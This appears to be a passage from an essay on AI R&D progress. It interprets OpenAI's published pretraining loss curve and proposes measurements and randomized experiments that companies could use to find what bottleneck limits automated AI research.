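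### What OpenAI's loss curve adds

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the best public data on progress at another company. The data are for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually followed. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

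OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

Loss depends on the amount of pretraining compute as well as the quality of the methods, and the second line is based on less than a year of models, so the results don't establish that OpenAI's software now improves seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it then applied two years of research at once in a model known as Spud, and it had plenty of spare compute to scale up further. gw doesn't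 insist on this explanation, but considers it the one that alternatives must improve on.

If that is right, the curve is a better example of a bottleneck than of automated research. Researchers kept finding improvements, but the company couldn't use them in a larger run until it had solved one problem, and then the accumulated gains came all at once. A forecast based on the two years before the fix would have been far too low, and one based on the months just after it would be far too high.

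Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply and noted that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Other measures of OpenAI's progress show no comparable break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model could get much better at predicting text without getting correspondingly more out of a long chain of reasoning. A large gain in one stage of training would then produce a smaller gain in the finished model until the later stages caught up.

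### Which numbers would identify the bottleneck?

All these measurements describe speed. To find the step that limits it, we need to know how that speed would change if a company had slightly more of one input and the same amount of the others. Companies already have much of the relevant data.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from March 2026, proposes measurements for companies and outside groups to track, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than to people. Data on researchers' time is especially useful when combined with code counts. The 45-fold increase in code fits a σ of 0.5 and an uplift of 3.7 if Anthropic's researchers now spend 4% of their time coding, but a σ of 1 and an uplift of 6.7 if they still spend half their time coding. A short time diary from a few hundred employees could therefore narrow the range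 considerably, if the company could also discount code of little value.

The share of spending that goes to capital is harder to interpret. Spending on compute covers both AI agents, which do the work of researchers, and the experiments they run. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing people or that experiments have become the scarce input. To show which, a company would have to report compute for agents and for experiments separately. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute, how much of the research AI does, and how well people oversee the agents. This would help if the compute categories distinguish experiments from agents and from final training runs. However, during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

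Different bottlenecks would leave different traces in a company's records.

| Suspected bottleneck | What to measure | What one would expect if it is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Waiting time for chips, and experiment compute each quarter | Longer queues as coding gets faster, and large gains when a team gets more chips |
| Choosing and judging experiments | Researchers' time on planning and review, and the share of tested ideas that the company adopts | More experiments per researcher but no more adopted improvements |
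| Run time | Length of each experiment and of each training cycle | Idle researchers and agents even when chips are free |
| Company decisions | Days between a finished result and approval to use it | Finished models or methods that wait for a signature |
| Training data | Gains from extra data with the same methods and compute | Better methods that bring little improvement until new data arrives |

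No single row is enough to show what is limiting research. A long queue for chips, for instance, may mean that compute is scarce or that agents are submitting experiments nobody has thought about. Comparing the queue with the share of ideas that succeed would help distinguish these causes. If the queue grows while that share stays the same, the company needs more chips, but if the share collapses, it needs better judgment about which experiments to run.

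Experiments would give stronger evidence than records. A company could randomly assign teams to receive extra chips, extra agents or an additional experienced reviewer, and compare how many of each group's improvements reached the next model. This extends Ho and Whitfill's proposal for random compute budgets to the other suspected bottlenecks. The company would be somewhat less efficient for a few months, but it would learn which of these resources to spend more on.

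Confidentiality is the main obstacle to publishing these measurements. Exact figures for research compute or algorithmic gains could help competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. But most of these measurements are useful as ratios. A company could report that its experiment compute had tripled since a given quarter while the typical wait for chips had doubled, without revealing how many chips it has or what its researchers discovered with them.
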